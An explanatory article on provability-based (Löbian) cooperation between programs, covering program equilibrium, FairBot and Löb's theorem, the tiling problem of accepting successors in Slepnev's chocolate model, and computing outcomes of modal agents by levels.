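# How far provability-based (Löbian) cooperation extends: from accepting successors to other decision problems

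## Background: programs that read each other, provability and Löb's theorem

In Löbian cooperation, computer programs choose their actions by searching for proofs about one another, and each cooperates because it has a proof that the others will. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, guarantees that such a proof exists even though each program's behaviour depends on that of the others. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who cannot see each other's reasoning do best to defect, but programs that can read each other's source code can instead cooperate in this way.

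### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable source code

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, for instance with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 (Row's payoff comes first):

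| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns one more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone). Both players get 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) has players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. In its example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use, and each delegates the decision to a program on a shared computer. A program is also a file, so other programs can read it. Each player's program takes the other player's source code as input and outputs C or D. X(Y) denotes the action of program X when its input is the code of program Y, and the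 players receive the ordinary payoffs for the actions X(Y) and Y(X). Every admissible program must halt, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a programming language without loops.

A pair of programs (X, Y) is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, if neither player could earn more by switching programs while the other's program stays the same. Let DefectBot be the program that ignores its input and defects, and CooperateBot the one that ignores its input and cooperates. No program can earn more than P against DefectBot, so mutual defection between two DefectBots is still an equilibrium, as it was in the original game.

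They are no longer the only such pair. A program now called CliqueBot compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. (A program can contain a description of its own source code through a technique called quining.) Two copies cooperate and earn R each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot faces defection and earns at most P, which is less than R. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium even when the game is played only once. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the basic concept to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) traces CliqueBot to Howard, who wrote it in BASIC, and to R. Preston McAfee, who in 1984 gave a formula for it in the theory of computable functions.

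CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, code comparison can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what the others cannot stop that player from getting.

CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. If someone renames a variable or adds a blank line in one of two copies, both defect, even though their behaviour towards other programs hasn't changed in any way that matters. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but then the designers of any two cooperating programs must have anticipated each other and done all the reasoning about whom to trust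 before the programs run. Running the opponent's code to see what it does doesn't help either, because if both programs do that, each simulation starts another one and neither finishes.

A player would like a program that cooperates based on what the opponent's program does, regardless of how that program is written. One way to establish this behavior is by proof, which can determine a program's output without running it. The programs then need a formal system for stating and proving facts about each other.

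### Peano Arithmetic and its own proofs

The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms give the basic rules for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication. They also include induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of x+1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. The notation PA ⊢ φ means PA proves the sentence φ.

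PA is about numbers, but we can give every formula and every finite list of formulas a code number. Checking whether list n is a correct proof of formula m is then a mechanical calculation on two numbers. For any computable relation, there is an arithmetical formula for which PA proves the right answer in each particular case. So there is a formula meaning "n codes a PA proof of the formula with code m", and from it we can build the sentence "some number codes a PA proof of φ", written □φ and read "box φ". Running a program is a mechanical calculation too, so "X(Y) = C" can also be a sentence of arithmetic.

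It is easy to confuse PA ⊢ φ with □φ. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains, the first is our own claim, made from outside PA, that a proof exists. The second is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA can use as a line in a proof. Three facts, which logicians call Löb's conditions, connect them:

- **Necessitation.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. An actual proof has a code number, and PA can check that number.
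- **Distribution.** PA ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ). Given a proof of φ→ψ and a proof of φ, put one after the other and add ψ as the last line.
- **Internal necessitation.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation again, but as a theorem of PA. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the full verification at about a dozen tedious pages.

A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. If PA is sound and proves that an opponent cooperates, the opponent does cooperate, so a program can act on the proof. Soundness also means that the sentence □φ→φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is true for every φ.

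PA cannot prove all of these truths about itself. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "PA does not prove a contradiction". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove this sentence if PA is consistent. Someone who trusts PA can add it as a new axiom, which gives PA+1. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, and adding its consistency as an axiom gives PA+2. In general, PA+(n+1) consists of PA+n and the axiom that PA+n is consistent. If PA is sound, so is every system in this sequence.

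The difference between PA and PA+1 matters even for the simplest opponent. PA proves that DefectBot defects against any program X, because its code does nothing else. But PA does not prove that there is no proof of the opposite, ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C]. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so ruling out such a proof requires ruling out inconsistency. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it proves the sentence. More generally, lacking a proof of φ is different from having a proof that φ is false, and neither gives PA a proof that φ has no proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, warn against the same confusion for programs that search only among proofs of limited length.

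### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not provable" and found it unprovable, though true. Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H. Is it provable, or not? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb answered the question three years later with a more general result:

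**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ→φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Henkin's sentence meets the condition of Löb's theorem, so it is provable in PA. Because PA is sound, "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" is true for every sentence φ, but Löb showed that PA proves it only when PA also proves φ.

The proof of Löb's theorem resembles an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is just what the sentence states. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". This change removes the paradox because going from "provable" to "true" requires a separate premise.

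The proof also needs the diagonal lemma. For any arithmetical property, the lemma gives a self-referential sentence that PA proves equivalent to "this sentence has the property". Here it gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Now suppose that PA ⊢ □φ→φ. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ→φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ→φ), one direction of line 1.
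3. □(ψ → (□ψ→φ)), by necessitation from line 2.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ→φ), by distribution from line 3.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ→□φ), by distribution from line 4.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
7. □ψ → □φ, by propositional logic from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by the assumption of the theorem.
9. □ψ → φ, by propositional logic from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □ψ, by necessitation from line 10.
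12. φ, by modus ponens (from "if p then q" and p, infer q) from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, true or false. The conclusion depends on line 8, which must be provable in PA, not merely true. When φ = ⊥, the theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since if PA proved □⊥→⊥, it would also prove ⊥.

### FairBot

FairBot uses line 8. It cooperates with an opponent X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, written PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C]. The definition mentions FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, since it cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate back. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

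What FairBot does against a copy of itself is much less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, so any such proof seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Mutual defection seems stable by comparison, because if there is no proof that either copy cooperates, both defect, and there is no cooperation to prove.

They cooperate nevertheless. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot(FairBot) = C". FairBot cooperates with its copy if φ has a proof, and PA can verify this from FairBot's code, so PA ⊢ □φ→φ. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ. The proof that each FairBot needs therefore exists, and both cooperate.

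The same reasoning does not prove mutual defection. Barasz and colleagues explain that FairBot's rule makes it cooperate when there is a proof of cooperation, but has no similar clause for a proof of defection. FairBot defects when a proof of cooperation is missing, and PA cannot infer from "there is a proof that FairBot defects" that there is no proof of the contrary without assuming its own consistency. Line 8 can therefore be used only for cooperation.

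The two-line proof has a weakness as an explanation, because it treats the two players' actions as one sentence. That is legitimate for identical copies, but it leaves open whether FairBot is just a more elaborate CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁(FairBot₂) = C" and B be "FairBot₂(FairBot₁) = C". FairBot₁ cooperates if PA proves B, and FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves A. PA proves each of these lines:

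1. (□A→B) ∧ (□B→A), by inspection of the two programs.
2. (□A∧□B) → (A∧B), by propositional logic from line 1.
3. □(A∧B) → (□A∧□B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part (necessitation and distribution).
4. □(A∧B) → (A∧B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A∧B, by Löb's theorem from line 4.

The argument needs only the two implications in line 1, so the programs don't have to have the same text. A FairBot written in another programming language satisfies the implications just as well. CliqueBot lacks this robustness. The pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. Each player earns R, and a player who switches to another program earns at most R if that program cooperates with FairBot, or P if it defects, because FairBot then defects too.

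Credit for the result belongs first to Vladimir Slepnev, whose proof Barasz and colleagues reproduce with his permission. LaVictoire and colleagues date his unpublished draft to 2012. An early form of the idea appears in *AI cooperation in practice*, a post Slepnev wrote on the forum LessWrong under the name Cousin_it. The post poses two puzzles about what programs will do. In the first, a program searches all proofs up to an enormous length for one showing that it returns 1, then returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. In the second, two programs, possibly with different proof systems and length limits, each look for a proof that they return the same value. Slepnev tentatively answered that the first program returns 1 and the other two cooperate, and added that he had studied the subject for four days.

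His proofs, as given on a wiki page, follow the twelve steps above, with a length limit added to each step that needs one. In that version, if the first program finds no proof that it returns 1, it looks for a proof that it returns 2, then 3. The output is still 1. The same construction cannot prove that the output is 2, a possibility raised by a reader of the post. Line 8 does not follow from the code for 2, because the program searches for a proof that it returns 1 first, so a proof that it returns 2 would not make it return 2.

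The 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues turned the observation into a general theory of agents whose actions depend on what is provable. The paper mostly uses an idealised FairBot, which would need an oracle to tell it whether a proof of any length exists. A version that must halt can search only proofs up to some length k, but two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

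Neither proof about FairBot uses the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs explain why cooperation is worth having, but the proofs rely only on the programs' definitions, from which PA can derive that a proof of the joint outcome would bring that outcome about. The same method could therefore have other uses. Barasz and colleagues listed several settings as open, including games with more than two players and games in which more than one outcome would suit everybody. The method also bears on an agent that must decide which successor programs to accept. Which other decision problems have an outcome worth proving and agents whose definitions ensure that a proof of that outcome would bring it about?

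## Where the question starts: deciding which successors to accept

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build another agent to carry on its work, has to decide which successors to accept. It should accept improved versions of itself and reject any that would abandon its goals. Researchers call this the tiling problem because, when each agent approves a successor built like itself, the agents form a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. *Seeking collaborators* (Demski, 2024) gives a general definition, in which a set of properties "tiles" if agents that have those properties will never modify themselves in a way that changes those properties.

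Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft paper about agents that accept a successor only on the basis of a proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the LessWrong post presenting the draft, Yudkowsky (2013) explained why the agents rely on proofs. If an agent only tests each new version statistically, every self-modification carries a risk of disaster. If that risk is an independent 1%, the probability of at least one disaster in a hundred modifications is 63%. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step.

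### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose agent A builds agent B to achieve some goal, and B acts only when it has proved in PA that its action will achieve the goal. A cannot check B's actions one by one beforehand, since it doesn't yet know what B will need to do. It needs a general guarantee that whenever PA proves that an action achieves the goal, the action does achieve it. Each instance of this guarantee has the form □φ→φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a sentence only if it already proves φ. So if A reasons in PA too, it cannot prove that B is safe, even though B reasons exactly as A does.

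Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. A can still approve a successor whose proof system is strictly weaker than its own, but then each generation must reason in a weaker system than the last. A also can't adopt the axiom that its own proofs are always right, because by Löb's theorem a system with that axiom proves everything, including that a disastrous successor is safe. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same two dangers: the agent's reasoning about successors may be so powerful that it approves obviously bad changes, or too weak to approve obviously good ones.

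One proposed way out is for the agent to believe, without proof, that its logic is sound. The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that every reasoner, human or not, has to hold such a belief anyway, and that an agent who holds it can trust a proof from any source. A commenter objected that a logic L plus the belief that L is sound is a new, stronger system. An agent using that system can trust agents that use only L, but not agents that share its belief, so it still can't trust itself. The post's author replied that an agent A needs to trust only its successor B's proofs in L, whatever else B believes. That is enough for one generation, but B will have to approve successors too. If B uses the belief to do so, A has to trust more than B's proofs in L.

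The 2013 draft avoids the obstacle with technical methods that its abstract calls only a partial answer, and it leaves agents that reason with probabilities as an open problem. Fallenstein and Soares showed that certain proof-based agents tile if they can prove some basic facts about their environment, and Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, gave one class of such environments. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turned to agents that maximise expected utility, citing Löb's theorem as a serious obstacle for agents that must prove things about their actions. Slepnev, who first proved that two FairBots cooperate, still used proofs but simplified the problem.

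### The chocolate model

In the toy model in Slepnev (2017), *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a program X is asked either whether it wants chocolate or, given the source code of another program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes to chocolate, every successor those programs accept does too, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. Programs can consult an oracle that tells them whether PA proves a given sentence, so the time a proof search takes doesn't matter.

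Always saying yes to chocolate is easy. The difficulty is in the second answer, for which the post and its comments contain six rules:

| Rule | X accepts Y if and only if | Accepts itself? | Winner, if PA is sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | never | no | yes |
| Copying | Y has the same source code as X | yes | yes |
| Provable winner | PA proves that Y is a winner | no | yes |
| Naive Löbian | PA proves that if X is a winner, so is Y | yes | no |
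| Step-counting | PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | yes | yes |
| Subset | PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts | yes | yes |

Slepnev likens refusing every successor to defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and accepting only exact copies to CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose source code matches its own. Both policies are safe, but even the second rejects a successor that differs only in the name of one variable.

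**The provable-winner rule** looks like the obvious improvement. If PA is sound, everything X accepts is a winner, so X is one too. But PA cannot prove this. Write W(Y) for "Y is a winner", and let N be a program that refuses chocolate. If PA proved W(X), it would also prove each of these lines:

1. X accepts N → W(N), since a winner accepts only winners.
2. □W(N) → W(N), from line 1 and X's acceptance rule.
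3. ¬W(N), because N refuses chocolate.
4. ¬□W(N), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ¬□⊥, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, W(N) included.

Line 5 is the statement that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So PA does not prove W(X), and X rejects an exact copy of itself, which is a simple case of the Löbian obstacle.

**The naive Löbian rule** asks for less. X no longer needs a proof that Y wins, only a proof that Y wins if X does. X now accepts itself, because W(X)→W(X) is a tautology. It also accepts everything else. For any program Y, PA proves:

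1. □(W(X)→W(Y)) → X accepts Y, by X's acceptance rule.
2. X accepts Y → (W(X)→W(Y)), since a winner accepts only winners.
3. □(W(X)→W(Y)) → (W(X)→W(Y)), from lines 1 and 2.
4. W(X)→W(Y), by Löb's theorem from line 3.

This argument does not depend on what Y does, so X accepts N, which makes X a loser. The implication in line 4 is true only because its "if" part is false. Such vacuous proofs are a danger for any rule that searches for proofs of conditional statements. Löb's theorem, which gave the two FairBots the proof they needed, here produces a proof of the required form for every program, however bad.

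### Counting the steps to a loss

Slepnev's repair compares how soon the two programs could lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. When a reader proposed a Y that runs X to the end and then refuses chocolate, Slepnev replied that he was counting generations, not steps of computation, so this Y loses in one step. Let Safeₙ(X) mean that X cannot lose in n steps or fewer. A winner is a program that is safe for every n. Under the step-counting rule, X accepts Y if and only if PA proves that, for every n, Safeₙ(X) → Safeₙ(Y).

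X accepts itself, since the condition is again a tautology. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. The proof that X is itself a winner goes by induction:

1. Safe₁(X) holds, because X always says yes to chocolate.
2. Suppose that Safeₙ(X) holds, and let Y be any program that X accepts.
3. PA proves Safeₙ(X) → Safeₙ(Y), by the acceptance rule.
4. That implication is true, **because PA is sound**.
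5. So Safeₙ(Y) holds, from lines 2 and 4.
6. Since Y could be any program that X accepts, Safeₙ₊₁(X) holds.

Line 4 is an assumption that the person analysing X makes from outside PA. PA cannot carry out the same induction. It proves Safe₁(X) but not even Safe₂(X), because Safe₂(X) implies that X rejects N, which means that PA fails to prove something and is therefore consistent. The rule works because it does not require such a proof. X only has to prove that Y is no more dangerous than X, which is trivial when Y is a copy of X.

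The argument that ruined the naive rule no longer applies once steps are counted. Under the naive rule, if X was a winner and accepted Y, it followed that Y was a winner, which was exactly the statement X needed a proof of. With steps counted, if X accepts Y and X is safe for n+1 steps, it follows only that Y is safe for n. To use Löb's theorem, PA would have to derive that Y is safe for n steps whenever X is safe for n, and for N this fails at the first step.

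Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, suggested the subset rule, which needs no counting, to Slepnev by email. Suppose PA is sound, X accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. Then X also accepts Z, so Z says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. The same holds for every later successor in the chain. X is therefore a winner, and it accepts itself because every set is a subset of itself.

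### Where Löb's theorem comes in

Slepnev called the step-counting rule a better way to apply Löbian cooperation, but the argument so far doesn't use Löb's theorem. The program accepts itself because of a tautology, and an induction shows that it is safe. FairBot, by contrast, needs the theorem even to cooperate with its own copy.

Löb's theorem becomes necessary when two people write step-counting programs separately. StepBot₁ requires a candidate Y to be as safe as StepBot₁, and StepBot₂ requires Y to be as safe as StepBot₂. Let φ be the sentence "for every n, StepBot₁ is safe for n steps if and only if StepBot₂ is". If PA proves φ, then PA can turn any proof that Y is as safe as one program into a proof that Y is as safe as the other. The two programs therefore accept exactly the same successors, and since both say yes to chocolate, φ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so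 PA proves □φ→φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so each program accepts the other. As with two FairBots that have different source code, the rule does not require the programs to be copies of each other.

Löb's theorem also settles part of the comparison with Wei Dai's rule. Slepnev asked whether the two programs accept each other and whether the rules are equivalent. He said only that he had found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and the subset rule doesn't, and he left the rest as an exercise.

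StepBot does accept SubsetBot, the program that follows the subset rule. Let φ now be the statement that SubsetBot is safe for at least as many steps as StepBot, and suppose that PA proves φ. If SubsetBot accepts Y, then PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts nothing that SubsetBot rejects, so PA proves that Y is at least as safe as SubsetBot. Combined with the proof of φ, this gives a proof that Y is at least as safe as StepBot, so StepBot also accepts Y. Since StepBot accepts everything that SubsetBot accepts, φ is true. PA therefore again proves □φ→φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ.

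If PA is sound, SubsetBot does not accept StepBot, whose step-counting rule is strictly more permissive. Let Z say yes to chocolate exactly when PA is consistent, and accept no successors. Let Y say yes to chocolate, and accept Z (and nothing else) exactly when PA is consistent. PA proves that Y is a winner, because whenever Y accepts Z, PA is consistent and Z says yes. StepBot therefore accepts Y. SubsetBot accepts Y only if PA proves that SubsetBot would accept Z whenever Y does. But SubsetBot accepts Z only if PA proves its own consistency, and PA proves that it cannot do this if it is consistent. PA could therefore supply the required proof only by proving itself inconsistent, which a sound PA does not do. So SubsetBot rejects Y, which even the provable-winner rule accepts. It also rejects StepBot, since a sound PA cannot prove that StepBot accepts only what SubsetBot accepts.

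### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) returns to the chocolate model and repairs the provable-winner rule differently. According to Payor, the rule fails because it requires one proof of fixed length to show that all future proofs, however long, can be trusted. The program could instead prove that whenever a successor comes along, a proof of that successor's safety will exist. Payor credits the idea to Giles, a forum contributor who proposed it about 13 years earlier.

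The old definition of "good" is the same as "winner". Under the new one, X is good\* if it takes the chocolate and □good\*(Y) holds for every Y that it accepts. The definition refers to itself only inside the box, so the diagonal lemma permits it. The new program takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if □good\*(Y), so it satisfies the definition of good\*. PA proves at once that the program is good\*, so the program accepts itself.

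Safety again depends on assuming, from outside PA, that PA is sound. If X is good\* and accepts Y, there is a proof in PA that Y is good\*. By soundness, Y is good\*, so Y takes the chocolate, and any successor it accepts is also provably good\*. Repeating this step along any chain of successors shows that X is a winner.

Löb's theorem makes all solutions of the circular definition provably equivalent, so a program that trusts its copies also trusts a variant built on a different solution. A commenter had objected that there might be many solutions, but withdrew the objection for this reason. The argument is the same as for StepBot₁ and StepBot₂. If PA proves that two solutions agree, then they have the same provable instances, so they do agree.

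Payor also sketches an argument, using Löb's theorem, that the new program accepts everything the provable-winner rule accepted. The argument assumes that when X accepts Y, PA can prove that X accepts Y. This is true of programs that accept a successor on finding a proof, but not of programs that accept one because some proof is missing. The program above that accepts Z only if PA is consistent is a counterexample to the claim, since PA proves that it is a winner but not that it is good\*.

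Payor gives another example of a program that the new rule wrongly rejects, one that accepts Y when □□good\*(Y) holds, meaning PA proves that a proof of Y's goodness exists. If PA is sound, that proof does exist, so this program accepts exactly the same successors as Payor's own. But to accept it, Payor's program would need PA to prove □□good\*(Y) → □good\*(Y) for every Y. For a Y that refuses chocolate, this amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem PA would then prove □⊥, its own inconsistency. Payor calls the method brittle because it relied on this problem having room for one more layer of provability just before the next proof search, and it does not give the program general trust in its own proof system.

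### Is accepting a successor like playing a game?

On the same day as the chocolate post, Slepnev (2017) proposed in *Self-modification as a game theory problem* that choosing a successor and playing the Prisoner's Dilemma have more in common than a shared theorem. He distinguished "single player" situations, in which an agent can work out the result of each action, from "multiplayer" ones, in which the result also depends on what other agents do. He argued that choosing a successor belongs with the multiplayer situations, because the agent has to rely on something as complex as itself that it cannot fully predict. An agent could then evaluate a proposed successor with the same code it uses for games. Slepnev concluded that a good theory of cooperation would also be a theory of stable self-modification, and that neither problem can be much easier than the other.

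The chocolate model supports the first half of this better than the second. In both settings, programs do better by looking for a proof about behaviour than by comparing source code, and Löb's theorem lets separately written programs rely on each other. But the method did not transfer mechanically. Slepnev first tried to carry it over with the naive rule, which accepts every loser, and he wrote that he was unsure of the right analogy between self-modification and game theory.

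The replies to his post describe ways strangers are harder to deal with than successors. An agent that builds its own successor knows what code it wrote and can run it in a closed test environment, whereas a stranger may present false source code. A stranger may also have different goals. Slepnev answered that sufficiently rational agents would bargain instead of fighting, perhaps by building a joint successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals, but he conceded that almost nothing was known about how such bargaining would go. This difficulty doesn't arise in the chocolate model, because a successor that refuses chocolate gains nothing from its predecessor's loss.

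Acceptance is also one-sided. X examines Y, and whether X wins does not depend on what Y would conclude about X, whereas two FairBots each act on a proof about the other. The proofs also differ in what they establish. PA proves that two FairBots both cooperate, which is the desired outcome, but for two StepBots it proves only that each is as safe as the other. To conclude that either StepBot is a winner, one must already trust PA.

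## Writing a problem as provability equations and computing the outcome

Each Löbian argument so far required finding the right sentence to apply Löb's theorem to. That was easy for FairBot and its copy, but harder for StepBot and SubsetBot. Barasz and colleagues defined a large class of programs, the modal agents, that don't require this search. Once their rules are written as formulas, anyone can work out what they do to each other by filling in a small table, without looking for a proof.

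### Writing the equations

Treat each action as an unknown that is true if the agent cooperates and false if it defects. For two separately written FairBots, let p be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and q be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Their rules give two equations:

- p ↔ □q
- q ↔ □p

The equation for any action of DefectBot is p ↔ ⊥, and for CooperateBot it is p ↔ ⊤, where ⊤ is a trivially true sentence such as 0 = 0. Other agents can have longer formulas, which combine such statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if" and may put one □ inside another. The only restriction is that every mention of another action must be inside a □, so the agent can act on what is provable about its opponent's action but not directly on the action itself. Logicians call such a formula fully modalized.

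A modal agent may also take into account how its opponent treats third parties. To keep these references from going round in circles, Barasz and colleagues give each agent a rank. X is a modal agent of rank k if there are a fully modalized formula φ and modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank less than k, such that for every agent Z, PA proves

[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

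An agent of rank 0, such as CooperateBot, DefectBot or FairBot, consults no third party. The definition also covers rules that mention X's own action or the third parties' actions towards Z, because such rules can always be rewritten in this form.

We set up a match by writing the equation for each player's action, then for every further action that appears in those equations, and so on. The list is finite because third parties always have lower rank than the agents that consult them.

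### Why there is exactly one solution

Without the boxes, such equations could have several solutions or none. If each player copies the other (p ↔ q and q ↔ p), mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the equations. If the first player copies the second and the second does the opposite of the first (p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p), the equations have no solution. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection to the approach of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in which strategies depend directly on the opponent's output.

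With the boxes, the equations always have exactly one solution. This follows from two theorems of provability logic, also called GL after Gödel and Löb. GL contains ordinary propositional logic, the necessitation and distribution rules for □, and Löb's theorem as an axiom, □(□A→A) → □A. If GL proves a formula, replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences gives a theorem of PA.

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that the equation p ↔ A(p) has a solution if p occurs in the formula A(p) only inside boxes. The solution is a formula B that does not contain p and for which GL proves B ↔ A(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the theorem to D. de Jongh and G. Sambin, who proved it independently in 1975, and illustrates it with Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p. The solution in this case is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so Gödel's self-referential sentence is equivalent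 to one that does not refer to itself.

The solution is also unique, a result that Alberucci and Facchini (2008), in *On Modal µ-Calculus and Gödel-Löb Logic*, attribute to Bernardi, de Jongh and Sambin. Löb's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose that PA proves both p ↔ A(p) and p′ ↔ A(p′). Then it also proves:

1. □(p↔p′) → (A(p)↔A(p′)), because A mentions its unknown only inside boxes.
2. □(p↔p′) → (p↔p′), from line 1 and the two equations.
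3. p↔p′, by Löb's theorem from line 2.

The forum post *A primer on provability logic* explains that both results extend to systems of several equations. A proof in its comments works like elimination in school algebra, solving one equation for its unknown in terms of the other unknowns, substituting the answer into the remaining equations, and repeating.

Two programs in different languages with the same modal formula therefore get the same results against any given modal agent.

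Alberucci and Facchini also give an algorithm for finding the solution by substitution. In the simplest case, where the unknown occurs once, inside a □ and not under a negation, it is enough to substitute the formula into itself once and replace the remaining unknown with ⊤. For the two FairBots, p ↔ □□p, so the solution is □□□□⊤, which is true, so both cooperate. For longer formulas, calculating by levels is usually easier.

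### Computing the outcome by levels

The calculation assigns a truth value to every statement at level 0, then at level 1, and so on:

- At level 0, every statement of the form □φ is true.
- At level n, □φ is true if φ is true at all levels below n.
- "And", "or", "not" and "if" have their usual meaning within each level.

The boxes at each level depend only on lower levels, and the actions at that level depend only on the boxes. So the equations are no longer circular, which also shows why they have exactly one solution.

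Logicians call the levels possible worlds. In the standard semantics, □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. For GL, accessibility must be transitive, and no chain of accessible worlds may go on forever. When a formula has no free variables, as in a match between modal agents, a single chain in which each level has access to every level below it is enough.

Level 0 represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. If PA is sound, no level describes the real situation, but the value that eventually stops changing as the levels increase is the real outcome.

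**The values always settle.** Once φ is false at some level, □φ is false at every higher level, so each box can change only once, from true to false. The boxes at one level also determine the boxes at the next, so if none changes between two consecutive levels, none changes afterwards. A match with k boxed statements, counting those inside other boxes, has therefore settled by level k.

**The settled value is the actual outcome.** Suppose an agent cooperates at level N and every level above it. The sentence with N boxes in front of ⊥ is true only at the levels below N (□⊥, for example, is true only at level 0). So "either that sentence is true or the agent cooperates" holds at every level. GL proves every sentence without free variables that holds at every level, so PA proves this one. The axioms of PA+N rule out the first alternative, so PA+N proves that the agent cooperates. If PA is sound,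 so is PA+N, and the agent does cooperate. The same argument works for defection. If an action settles at level N, PA+N is the weakest system in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2, … that proves the outcome.

For **FairBot against FairBot**, the table is short:

| Level | □p | □q | FairBot₁ (p ↔ □q) | FairBot₂ (q ↔ □p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |

The boxes are the same at both levels, so both agents cooperate. Their actions stay the same from level 0 onward, so PA itself proves the outcome. The outcome is mutual cooperation because every box is true at level 0 and FairBot cooperates when its box is true. Two agents that instead defect if they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, both defect at every level.

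For **FairBot against DefectBot**, let d be "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot", which is false at every level:

| Level | □d | FairBot (cooperates if □d) | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | D | D |

FairBot cooperates only at level 0, where PA proves everything. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not.

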